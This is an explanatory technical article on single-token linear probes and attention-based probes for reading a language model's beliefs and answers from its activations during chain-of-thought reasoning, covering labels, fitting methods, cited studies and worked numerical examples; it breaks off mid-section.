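# Single-token linear probes and attention-based probes for reading a language model's beliefs

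## What a probe reads and what counts as a belief

To continue a text, a language model turns each piece of it into long lists of numbers, called vectors, that no one can read directly. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those vectors to find out what information they hold, such as whether a sentence is true or which option of a multiple-choice question the model will pick. The technique is older than today's large language models. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) dates the first studies to 2015, when researchers predicted grammatical and semantic properties of words from their vectors, and says a main motive for the work is that such vectors are hard to interpret.

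There are two broad kinds of probe for long texts. A single-token linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries in the model's internal state at one token. An attention-based probe takes the states at many tokens and learns how much weight to give each. The choice matters most for models that write a chain of thought, the reasoning text before the final answer. This text can run to thousands of words, and if the model has something like a belief about where the reasoning is heading, it is not obvious where to look for it.

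### From tokens to activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In most current models each layer has two parts, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe in detail. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms what has collected at each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum:

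vector after layer *l* = vector after layer *l* − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. An activation is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer, and the probes discussed here take activations as input. Each activation is a vector of 2,560 numbers in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the latest token's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again, so the reasoning it writes becomes part of its input.

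Attention lets one activation hold information about more than one word. An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. For the token at position *i*, a head assigns a weight to every position *j* up to and including *i*, with the weights summing to one. It then linearly transforms the activations at those positions, sums them using the weights, and adds the result to the stream at *i*. Elhage and colleagues describe a head's basic function as moving information from one token's stream to another's, and they believe that part of a token's stream is often devoted to information about other tokens. By the middle layers, the activation at the question mark ending a question may therefore contain a good deal of information about the whole question.

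The restriction to positions up to *i* is known as causal attention. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as standard in the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, although OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of its recent models. Causal attention is useful for probing because nothing the model writes later can change the activations of earlier tokens. Anything an experimenter finds in the activations of the question's tokens was therefore there before the reasoning began.

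*MicroLens* (2026) uses this to check single questions by eye. Its viewer applies a lens, a tool that translates an activation into a ranked list of likely words, to each token of the prompt. In one example, the answer is Canberra. At the question mark, "Canberra" ranks first from layer 25 of 34 with one lens and from layer 27 with another, long before the model writes "Australia" in its reasoning. Probes can also predict actions early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool. In some cases, the probe succeeded before the model had produced any reasoning tokens.

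### Training and testing a probe

To train a probe, the experimenter freezes an already trained language model, runs it over a set of texts, stores the activations from a chosen layer and labels each example. In Belinkov's notation, the model produces a representation *f*ₗ(*x*) of the text *x* at layer *l*, and the probe *g* maps that representation to a property *z*. Only the probe's weights change during training. A linear probe with a yes-or-no label has one weight for each entry of the activation, plus a constant. For a four-option question, it has one such set for each option.

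A probe with thousands of weights can fit a small training set by chance, so its score should come from texts it has never seen. All tokens from one question should be on the same side of the split, because neighbouring tokens in a chain of thought have much in common and a probe trained on some of them could easily predict the rest. Choices such as the layer or model should also not depend on the test results. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026), a study of health records, followed the usual practice of choosing its main model by validation accuracy, without using the test set. It also kept its probe linear so that any success could be attributed to the frozen representations rather than to the power of the classifier.

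With two classes, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false statements scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is calculated without choosing a cut-off between "yes" and "no", so a high value does not guarantee that the cut-off used in practice is a good one.

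Accuracy is the usual measure for four-option questions, with chance at 25%, or slightly more if the model favours some letters. When a probe runs along a whole chain of thought, researchers must also choose how to combine its accuracy across positions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study of large reasoning models, averages accuracy over all positions within each question, then over questions. A probe scores well on this measure only if it is right early as well as at the end.

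Belinkov's main warning is that a good score shows only that the activations contain information about the property. It doesn't show that the model uses that information to produce its output, because the probe's training never involved the model's own task. A poor score is also ambiguous, since the information may be present in a form that this type of probe cannot detect.

### Three labels for one question

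In this field, "belief" is defined operationally as whatever an experimenter can decode from the activations about what the model takes to be true or what it will answer. Philosophers have proposed stricter criteria, which a decodable state may not meet. Even under the looser definition, a claim about a model's belief is only as clear as the label used for the probe, and researchers use at least three kinds of label that are easy to confuse.

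In an invented example, a model must choose the largest desert on Earth from (A) the Sahara, (B) the Antarctic, (C) the Gobi and (D) the Arabian Desert. The model reasons for a few paragraphs and answers A. The correct answer is B, because polar deserts count.

This example is labeled B if the probe is trained to predict the correct answer, and A if it is trained to predict the model's final answer. If a probe reliably predicts B on questions like this one, where the model answers A, that would suggest that the model encodes the correct answer but fails to use it, or that the probe has learned the geography itself. If a probe reliably predicts A, that would show that the model's mistake can be detected from its activations before the model states it.

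The model's answer and the correct answer are hard to tell apart as labels because capable models are mostly right. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, a probe that perfectly predicts the model's answers scores 90% against the correct ones, and vice versa. Only the ten errors show which of the two a probe tracks. Boppana and colleagues trained their probes on the model's own final answer and used the correct answer separately, to measure what happens when the reasoning is stopped early because the probe is confident. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) also uses the model's final answer, in this case to yes-or-no questions, and reads it from the last token before the reasoning starts. The study randomises which answer is labelled (A) and which (B), so that the probe has to pick up the content of the answer rather than the letter.

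The third kind of label describes the situation or the user. If a user asks the desert question and mentions primary-school homework, an experimenter might train a probe to detect that the user is a child, or that the exchange is an exam. Whoever wrote or annotated the conversation supplies this label, and it doesn't depend on the model's answer. Even a perfect probe for the user's age therefore wouldn't show that any probe could predict the answer, or vice versa.

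Even the final-answer label can mislabel the middle of a chain of thought, because it assigns the model's final answer to every earlier point. In an example from Boppana and colleagues, their probe put 90% confidence on one option of a Python syntax question after the model had gone through the choices. At step 38, the written reasoning identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the reasoning and the probe switched to a different option. Scored against the final answer, the earlier readings count as errors, though they may well have matched what the model would have answered at the time. Forced answering, which cuts off the chain of thought and makes the model answer immediately, gives a label for the current moment, but it puts the model in a situation it would not have reached by itself.

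Information about the word a model is about to write can also pass for a belief about the answer. A model names the options while weighing them, and just before it writes "Antarctic" its activation must contain the information needed to produce that word. A probe could therefore read B at that point, even in a chain of thought that was always going to end in A. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this on a synthetic reasoning task in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They trained the same small single-token reader twice on the same positions, once to predict the option about to appear and once to predict the final answer. Each position came just before the model first named a wrong option, when it had not yet mentioned the right one. In Qwen3.5-4B, the reader identified the upcoming option 96.6% of the time, against a baseline of 23.4%, and the final answer 22.1% of the time, against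 a baseline of 18.6%. The final answer became readable only as the model was about to write it in its conclusion. Accuracy rose from 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer to 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after.

That is a serious problem for calling a decodable answer a decision, but it is not universal. Han and colleagues applied an attention-based reader to Qwen3-8B's whole chain of thought on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found the final answer much easier to read than the upcoming mention. The two experiments differ in model, task, positions and reader, so the reason for the reversal is unknown. The synthetic-task analysis also covers only chains of thought that ended correctly, so the final answer is always the correct answer and the low figures apply to both.

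### Where in the text a belief can sit

A belief about a single fact often has a natural place to probe, such as the last token of the sentence that states the fact. A belief about the conclusion of a long argument has no such place, and a model could hold it in several ways.

The model might store the answer at one token. In the Canberra example, at least as far as the lens shows, the answer is present at the question mark, and the model can retrieve it at later tokens through attention when needed. Or the model might repeat the answer at many tokens, so that an experimenter could read it almost anywhere. There is some reason to doubt that models usually do this. Elhage and colleagues note that the layers have far more information to pass on than the residual stream has room for, and they report hints that some components erase old contents to free up space. A model might therefore plausibly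 leave out an answer that the next few words don't require.

The remaining possibility is that several activations together determine the answer, though none contains it alone. For example, a chain of thought on the desert question might reject the Gobi in its second sentence, the Arabian Desert in its fifth and the Antarctic in its ninth. Together, the three rejections imply the Sahara, but no activation has to represent "Sahara" until the model writes its conclusion, because attention lets the model combine information from all three passages at that point. A probe that could also combine them would produce the answer before the model wrote it. But the probe would have done some of the reasoning itself, making it harder to tell whether the model already believed the answer or the probe computed it.

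Boppana and colleagues encountered this problem in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Their single-token linear probes stayed near chance for most of the chain of thought, while attention probes on the same activations succeeded. They attribute this to the model updating its state at particular tokens rather than maintaining the answer at every position. The result supports that explanation, but it doesn't show whether the whole answer is present at a few shifting positions or exists only in a combination of positions, since an attention probe can succeed in the first case by finding the right token.

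An attention probe's reading can also stay steady even if the answer isn't present at every step. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% from the start of the reasoning to the end. At each step the probe has access to everything before it, so one clear copy of the answer near the end of the question would be enough to produce these readings.

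### The trade-off

An attention-based probe might therefore detect beliefs about a whole line of reasoning that single-token probes miss. It would probably need more data, take more compute to train and provide no steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed direction that an experimenter adds to a model's activations while it runs, to change its outputs or judgments. The weights of a linear probe provide a candidate steering vector. The sections below test each of these claims in turn.

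"A probe with attention" can mean two very different things. One is a small attention probe, which learns a weighting over tokens and then scores the weighted average of their activations. It adds a few vectors of weights to a frozen model. The other is a fine-tuned copy of the whole language model, which takes the activations of the chain of thought as input and reports on them. The copy has billions of weights and all the original's capacity to reason, so the amount of compute it needs is a far more pressing concern. The concern about steering may not apply in the same way to the small probe, because its last step is still a weighted sum.

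## How a linear probe on one token works

A linear probe on one token turns an activation *x* into a score, *w*·*x* + *b*, where *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. Suppose an activation has two entries, *x* = (1, 3), and the probe has *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = 0.5. The score is 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5. Scores above zero count as "yes" and scores below zero as "no", so this is a weak "no". The weights *w* define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends on how far the activation lies along it.

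The experimenter first chooses a layer, and the best one depends on the property being probed. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) looked for the layer where the average score of positive examples rises most steeply. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this was layer 14 for truthfulness and layer 22 for toxicity. Probes for the final answer of a chain of thought tend to work best fairly deep in the model. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found the highest accuracy between the middle and the last layer, and used layer 48 of 64 for its analysis of Qwen3.

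The choice of token matters just as much. Researchers often use the last token of the prompt or the last token of a reasoning step, because these positions play the same role in every example. The last step is to fit *w* and *b* to the labelled activations.

### Three ways to fit the weights

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*)). The score of −0.5 above becomes a probability of 0.38. The fitting procedure then looks for the weights that minimise

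average of −log(probability assigned to the true label) + λ‖*w*‖²

The first term is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second is the L2 penalty, which grows with the squared size of the weights. It limits the probe's ability to fit a small training set by chance. A larger λ forces the probe to rely on patterns that many examples share. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits its probes this way, after rescaling the entries of each activation to a common spread. Without this rescaling, the penalty would weigh more heavily on entries with small values.

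Ridge classification uses the same penalty with a different measure of error. It codes the two labels as *y* = +1 and *y* = −1 and minimises

sum of (*y* − *w*·*x* − *b*)² + λ‖*w*‖²

Ridge regression has an exact solution that a computer can find quickly, which helps when an experimenter wants to try many layers and penalty strengths. However, if the target for a positive example is +1, a score of +3 counts as a large error, even though the probe has classified the example correctly and with confidence. Logistic regression would give that example a small loss.

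The mass-mean direction involves no search at all. The experimenter averages the activations of the "yes" examples, averages those of the "no" examples and subtracts:

*w* = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The method has no penalty to tune and doesn't minimise any classification error. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* uses this direction and scores each new activation by its cosine similarity to *w*, which doesn't depend on the activation's length.

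The mass-mean direction can rank examples wrongly because it ignores how much each entry varies within a class. Suppose the "yes" activations are (2, 5) and (2, −3), and the "no" activations are (0, 4) and (0, −4). The first entry separates the classes perfectly, while the second is mostly noise. The class averages are (2, 1) and (0, 0), so the mass-mean direction is (2, 1). It gives the "yes" examples scores of 9 and 1 and the "no" examples scores of 4 and −4, so it ranks one of the four pairs wrongly. Logistic regression and ridge classification with a light penalty would put almost all the weight on the first entry and rank every pair correctly. With few examples and thousands of entries, though, their extra freedom can also lead them to fit noise. The mass-mean direction is also often added to the model's activations to steer it.

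### One position, every position or a shared direction

A claim that linear probes can or can't read a model's answer is incomplete without the token positions where the probe was fitted and tested. Published experiments use single-token probes in three quite different ways, and comparisons of these experiments often fail to distinguish them.

A fixed-position probe reads one place in each text. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* trains probes at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning starts, using 500 examples for training and 500 for testing. Across five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, the AUROC for predicting the final answer was at least 0.988 on spotting anachronisms and at least 0.993 on judging social behaviour, but ranged from 0.688 to 0.878 on logical deduction. The study attributes the lower scores to models needing the chain of thought for deduction,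 so the answer doesn't exist yet at the colon. This explanation fits the differences between tasks, but not the differences between models on deduction. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on that task, going from 65.4% to 89.6% correct, yet it also had the highest AUROC before reasoning, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest.

The second option is to fit a separate probe for each position. This makes most sense when every text has the same format, so that the tenth token always has the same role. In ordinary prose, the tenth token might be a verb in one example and a comma in another. Separate probes can find the answer even if the model encodes it differently at each position, so high accuracy at all positions wouldn't show that the model holds one stable belief throughout the text.

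A shared probe applies a single *w* and *b* at every position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* fits one probe for each task and layer to activations from the whole chain of thought. The label is whether copying an activation into a run where the model answers directly, without reasoning, makes the model give the right answer. On average, copying led to the right answer for 17% of the activations in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

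A shared probe is well suited to tracking a belief over time because its readings at different points are on the same scale. But it relies on the model encoding the belief the same way at every position. If "option A" were encoded along one direction at the ends of sentences and the opposite direction in the middle, the two patterns would cancel, and a shared probe could score at chance while separate probes scored perfectly. A null result from a shared probe therefore rules out only a linear encoding of the answer that stays the same across positions.

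### The final answer in Gemma 3 27B

An experiment on Gemma 3 27B, a larger open model from Google, tested whether linear probes can follow the answer through a chain of thought. The experimenter took 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and reduced the options for each to the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer. Option A was correct in 250 questions and option B in the other 250, so guessing would score about 50%. The model reasoned about each question before choosing an option.

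The experimenter stored activations from the last 100 tokens of each chain of thought, at layers spread through the model, and trained ridge probes on them to predict the correct answer. The published description equates ridge classification with L2-penalised logistic regression, so it is unclear which the experiment used. Testing used three-fold cross-validation, which tests each third of the questions with a probe trained on the other two thirds. All 100 activations from a question stayed in the same third. This matters only if one probe learns from many positions, so the probe appears to have been shared across positions and trained on 50,000 activations from only 500 independent questions.

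The linear probe's accuracy stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens, then rose slowly, reaching the model's own accuracy of 86% in the last 10. The chains of thought averaged about 260 tokens, so the answer was hard to read until the final 15%. The experimenter concluded that the model uses its reasoning as a scratchpad and works out the answer very late, by attending over everything it has written. Two simple non-linear probes did much worse than the linear one.

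The near-chance readings are fairly convincing. The experimenter chose the penalty on the same folds used to report accuracy, which tends to inflate accuracy slightly, and the probe still scored close to chance. But the experiment didn't cover the first 160 or so tokens of an average chain of thought. The label was also the correct answer rather than the model's answer, so the final 86% doesn't show which of the two the probe was tracking.

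Alternatively, the model may have decided on an answer before the probe could detect it. The questions covered many subjects, so all the "A" examples shared only the option's place in the prompt. If the model had settled on "nitrogen" halfway through its reasoning but hadn't yet connected nitrogen with the second option, the probe would have had nothing to detect. When the experimenter translated the probe's direction into vocabulary, "second" was among the words most strongly associated with option B, which the prompt introduced as the second answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, by contrast, "yes" meant the same thing throughout a task, such as that a sentence about sports was plausible. A single direction could represent that without reference to options, which may partly explain why the paper's probes succeeded so early.

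The probes could read the answer earlier in the chain of thought when the experimenter used a second version of the prompt. This version asked for the probability that A was correct, and told the model to decide which answer it believed, state its confidence, and then convert this into a probability. The experimenter thinks these instructions made the model commit to an answer early and spend the remaining tokens on the calculation. If so, the probes were tracking the point where the model stated its answer in both versions.

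Even a probe on the last token can perform poorly. In Gemma 2 9B, the probe's accuracy dropped suddenly at that position. The experimenter suggested that this was because the model always ends with the same few formatting symbols, which it can predict without using the answer.

### An earlier null result

Earlier experiments on five Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, found a similar result with a different label. These probes used middle-layer activations to predict the answer the model would eventually give. The questions were simple arithmetic problems with three options. All but the smallest model got 79% to 88% of them right with a chain of thought, and none reached 50% without one.

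For most of the reasoning, the probes barely beat chance. Their probability for the correct answer rose above 90% near the end, mainly because the model was writing the answer down. A typical chain of thought ended by dividing 6,000 by 50, getting 120 and naming the matching option. The experimenter had removed the option's letter from the data but kept the number, and the first large peak in probability came at the number. Training only on the last part of the text made no noticeable difference, and a small neural network did little better than a linear probe. Probes for the answer's numerical value, which would have avoided the problem of abstract option letters, also mostly failed.

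Two further tests help to explain the failure. In one, the experimenter restarted the reasoning from intermediate points and let the model finish it ten times. On questions that the model had originally got right, almost all the new chains of thought reached the same answer, except in the smallest model. The other test used forced answering, and even 60% to 80% of the way through the reasoning, the models did little better than at the start. So the model would nearly always go on to reach the same answer, but it couldn't yet state it. A probe may fail under these conditions because the answer isn't there yet.

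That defence doesn't work for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions that the experimenter tried more briefly. The models could often answer these correctly from a partial chain of thought, but the linear probes did even worse than on arithmetic and still largely failed at the very end. The probes therefore missed at least some of the information available to the model.

The experimenter also trained probes on the answers that the models gave when interrupted, hoping for a better label than the final answer. These probes scored much better at first, but most of the improvement disappeared once the experimenter balanced the data. The smaller models tended to choose certain option letters, and the letters they preferred changed from one sentence of the reasoning to the next, so a probe could score well by detecting which sentence its input came from.

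Both sets of experiments used models that weren't specially trained for long reasoning, but such training doesn't obviously make the answer easier to read from one token. The linear probes that Boppana and colleagues trained on DeepSeek-R1 averaged 31.85%, not far above chance. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* repeated its fixed-position test on GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The AUROC was considerably lower than in the ordinary models on every task except anachronisms, where it still exceeded 0.9. The paper suggests that more of the computation that determines a reasoning model's answer happens within the chain of thought.

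### Whether an intermediate answer is right

One token can be enough when the label means the same thing in every question and the model can be expected to represent it at a predictable place. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the correctness of an answer as the label in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. Reasoning models often arrive at an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and try again. The researchers used words like these to split each chain of thought into chunks. Another language model extracted the answer from each chunk and compared it with the true one. The probe read the last token of the chunk, at the last layer, and predicted whether the answer was right.

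The researchers compared many settings for the probe, including whether to give it one hidden layer, which would make it non-linear. For each combination of model and dataset, they picked the smallest of the ten most accurate probes, and in 15 of the 24 combinations that probe was linear. For a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.82 on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. It was only 0.67 on KnowLogic, a logic benchmark.

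The probe also had some success before the model finished writing the answer. On MATH, its accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway through and 79% at the end. But about 77% of the chunks in the training data had correct answers, so a rule that labeled every answer correct would do about as well as the probe does at the end of a chunk. AUROC is better evidence, because such a rule would score only 0.5 on it.

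Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the model once the probe's confidence in an intermediate answer was high enough. With a threshold of 0.85, the model wrote about 24% fewer tokens and got 88.2% of the MATH problems right, compared with 88.6% when it reasoned to the end. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers was up to five percentage points less accurate for the same number of tokens. The probe's output is therefore useful for deciding when to stop. Some of this usefulness could come from information about the question rather than the answer, since a probe that detected easy problems would also help identify where stopping early is safe.

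The direction doesn't work reliably on other subjects. A probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.80 on MATH but 0.56 on KnowLogic, close to chance. A correctness probe also estimates only whether the model's upcoming answer is right, not whether that answer is A or B.

### Arithmetic, one step at a time

Arithmetic is a stricter test because the experimenter knows every intermediate value. In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", where it takes one step to find B and two to find A. All problems of a given type had the same format, so they could train a separate probe for every combination of token, layer and variable. Each probe predicted which of the ten digits the variable equaled. They trained the probes on 10,000 problems and tested them on 2,000.

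In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the chain of thought read B with 99.7% accuracy and A with 54.7%. The researchers concluded that models solve one-step problems while reading the question and leave longer calculations for the written reasoning. They revised this conclusion in a later version of the study, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026). If "2 + 3" appeared in the new training set, it no longer appeared in any test problem. The accuracy before the chain of thought fell sharply:

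| Value read in Qwen2.5-7B | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| B, one step | 99.7% | 50.5% |
| A, two steps | 54.7% | 17.9% |
| C, one step, not needed for the answer | 99.1% | 43.7% |

The new split most likely caused the fall, since the two versions otherwise use very similar problems and probes. There are at most 110 sums and differences of two digits with a one-digit result, so 10,000 training problems would include each one about 90 times. The probe could then learn that an activation containing "2 + 3" goes with the label 5, whether or not the model had done the addition. The third row had also supported the claim that models compute every value they can and then leave the unnecessary ones unused. In the later version, Kudo and colleagues suggest instead that models may not compute the unnecessary values.

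During the chain of thought, however, the single-token probes reached 100% accuracy for both A and B in this model, even with the stricter split. Accuracy rose a few tokens before each value appeared in the text. When the researchers swapped activations between problems, swaps within the chain of thought often changed the final answer, while swaps within the question had little effect. This agrees with the probe results and doesn't depend on anything a probe might have memorised.

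So a linear probe can follow reasoning closely if its target is the value the model is working on at that moment. Even then, as Belinkov warned, the probe may recover information the model doesn't use. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) trained logistic probes on the last token of each step in a bracket-matching task, which requires tracking how many brackets are still open. In Gemma 2 9B, the probes recovered that number with 82.0% accuracy, although the model's own accuracy on the task was 0.0%.

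## How an attention probe reads a whole chain of thought

The single-token probes did well on arithmetic partly because the problems had a fixed format, so the experimenters knew which token to probe. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model might settle on an answer in the third sentence of one example and the thirtieth of another. An attention probe uses the same labels as a linear probe to learn which tokens to read, so no one has to mark the relevant ones.

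### The query and the value

The simplest attention probe has two lists of weights, each as long as one activation. The query vector *q* sets how much each token counts, and the value vector *v* sets what the probe reads there. For a text with activations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the probe gives token *j* the weight

*a*ⱼ = exp(*q*·*x*ⱼ) / [exp(*q*·*x*₁) + … + exp(*q*·*x*ₙ)]

This function, the softmax, makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to one. The probe's score is then

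*f* = *a*₁(*v*·*x*₁) + … + *a*ₙ(*v*·*x*ₙ) + *b*

where *b* is a constant. Since *v* is the same at every token, the probe would get the same score by averaging the activations with the weights *a*ⱼ and applying *v* to the result. Its last step is therefore an ordinary linear probe. If *q* is zero, all the weights are equal and the whole thing reduces to a linear probe on the mean activation.

In the language model's own attention, every token has its own query, computed from its activation, so each head produces a weight for every pair of tokens. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes the probe's version as attention with one learned query token. This query is fixed after training, and each token gets a single weight.

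*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) shows how the two vectors work together. Its probe flags conversations in which a model's response could have serious real-world consequences. In one example, the words "money" and "launder" had high scores on both *q* and *v*, and the probe classified the text as high-stakes. In another, "jammer" had a high score on *v*, but the probe classified the text as low-stakes because "research" and "purposes" had higher scores on *q* and low scores on *v*. These scores show which positions the probe relied on, but not exactly what information it used there, because the activation at "purposes" also contains information about earlier words.

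### One informative token among 260

Suppose a chain of thought has 260 tokens, about the average in the Gemma 3 27B experiment, and each activation has only two entries. One token, somewhere in the middle, has the activation (1, *s*), where *s* is +1 if the model believes the answer is A and −1 if it believes B. The 1 marks the token that encodes the belief. All the other activations are (0, 0).

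Take an attention probe with *q* = (8, 0), *v* = (0, 1) and *b* = 0. At the informative token, *q*·*x* is 8, and exp(8) is about 2,981. At each of the other 259 tokens, *q*·*x* is 0, and exp(0) is 1. The informative token therefore gets a weight of 2,981/3,240, or about 0.92, and the probe's score is 0.92*s*. The table shows what happens when a probe reads the same direction, (0, 1), but pools the tokens in other ways that McKenzie and colleagues tried:

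| Pooling | Score if *s* = +1 | Score if *s* = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.004 | −0.004 |
| Maximum | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum of 40-token rolling means | 0.025 | 0 |
| Attention | 0.92 | −0.92 |

Mean pooling's small scores, *s*/260, are a problem because real activations are noisy. Without noise, the probe could simply multiply the scores by 260. Suppose the second entry of each of the other 259 activations contains noise with a standard deviation of 1, the same size as the signal. The noise is then about 16 times as large as the signal after mean pooling, whereas the signal is about 185 times as large as the noise after attention pooling. Maximum pooling also does badly, because if the noise is normally distributed, the largest of the 259 values is almost always above 2, twice the size of the signal.

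The example favors the attention probe because the marker in the first entry has no noise. In a real model, the marker would be noisy, and there might be no direction that distinguishes the informative token in every text. An attention probe has no advantage over the mean if *q* cannot separate the informative token from the others.

### Several heads and several answers

A probe can have several heads, each with its own query and value, and add up their scores. For a question with four options, each head has one value vector per option, which produces four scores that a further softmax turns into probabilities. EleutherAI's version also has a position bias. A head's weight for token *j* is proportional to

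exp(*q*ₕ·*x*ⱼ + *p*ₕ *j*)

where *p*ₕ is one extra number that the head learns. If *p*ₕ is 0.1, a token ten places earlier than another one with the same content gets 37% of its weight. As *p*ₕ grows, the last token takes all the weight, so a last-token linear probe is a limiting case of this design. A negative *p*ₕ favours the beginning of the text.

EleutherAI tested the design on two small Gemma models and a wide range of text classification tasks. Extra heads mostly helped, and going from one head to two made about as much difference as going from two to eight. But the extra heads also spread the attention weights more evenly over the text, which makes it harder to tell which tokens the probe depends on.

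### Where the design came from

The earliest attention probe that EleutherAI knows of appeared in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), which mainly tested probes built on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. Earlier work had reported that probes on these features slightly outperformed ordinary ones, and the researchers wanted to know why their own experiments had given a different result.

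One possible reason was that the earlier comparison pooled many tokens in a way that suited the autoencoder. It took the maximum over the text of each autoencoder feature, and did the same with each entry of the activation for the ordinary probe. A feature often means something by itself, but a single entry of an activation usually doesn't, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooling entries this way works poorly. They needed a better way for an ordinary probe to use many tokens, so they wrote down the one-head formula above.

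Across 60 datasets, autoencoder probes with maximum pooling beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time. When the researchers added attention pooling to the ordinary probes, and chose between pooled and last-token versions for both methods, the autoencoder probes won 8.7% of the time. Much of their apparent advantage had come from reading more tokens. Any comparison of an attention probe with a last-token probe has the same problem, because the two differ in how much of the text they receive as well as in how they process it.

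McKenzie and colleagues then used the one-head probe as a monitor, on activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. They compared it with a closely related probe, the softmax probe, which uses one direction both to weight the tokens and to read them. EleutherAI added the extra heads and the position bias. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, part of Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) put a small neural network before the attention step. For chains of thought, Boppana and colleagues used Kantamneni and colleagues' earlier design.

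### Training on prefixes

A probe trained only on complete chains of thought can predict the final answer simply by giving all its attention weight to the sentence where the model states it. Such a probe would be nearly useless halfway through the reasoning, before the model has written that sentence.

Boppana and colleagues avoided this by training on random prefixes. They might cut a 1,000-token chain at token 130 in one round of training and at token 720 in another, using the model's final answer as the label both times. The probe therefore has to learn to find evidence wherever it appears. Because the language model uses causal attention, a single run can provide the activations for all the prefixes.

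After training, the researchers evaluated the probe at every position. At token *n*, the sums in the formula stop at *n*, so the probe gives a probability for each of the four options based on the text so far. Plotting these probabilities along the text shows how the probe's reading of the answer changes. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer and reported the best one. In DeepSeek-R1, successful probes beat chance (about 28% here) while the model was still processing the question.

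A probe trained on prefixes forecasts the model's final answer. If 60% of the training prefixes with a certain pattern came from chains that ended in answer A, the probe minimises its training loss for that pattern by giving A a probability of 60%. When the probe gives A that probability midway through a new chain, the model might be undecided, or it might have decided in a form that the probe can't detect. Boppana and colleagues found that their DeepSeek-R1 probe was well calibrated on MMLU, meaning that its confidence closely matched how often it was right, but calibration doesn't show which explanation is correct in a particular case.

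Attention probes are also harder to train than ridge or logistic probes, which have a single best solution that standard methods reliably find. In an attention probe, the best *v* depends on *q* and vice versa, so the experimenter has to adjust them together in small steps. If the label is "yes", a step raises the weight of tokens whose value is above the current weighted average and lowers the weight of the rest. If the early steps put more weight on the wrong tokens, training may never shift it to the right ones. EleutherAI starts with *q* at zero, so that content has no effect on the weights at first.

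An attention probe can fail because of its training settings. Boppana and colleagues' probe for DeepSeek-R1 reached 87.98% accuracy with a learning rate of 0.001, but about 25.5% with a learning rate of 0.00001 and the same 20 passes through the data. In a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, probes failed at most layers and did well at a few, which the researchers suspected was due to unstable training rather than a real difference between the layers. A null result from an attention probe is therefore weak evidence unless the experimenter has tried several settings and starting points. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation loss.

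### What one head can and cannot combine

A one-head probe can draw on every token, but it combines them in a very limited way. Suppose the probe says "yes" when its score is above a threshold *t*:

*a*₁(*v*·*x*₁) + … + *a*ₙ(*v*·*x*ₙ) + *b* > *t*

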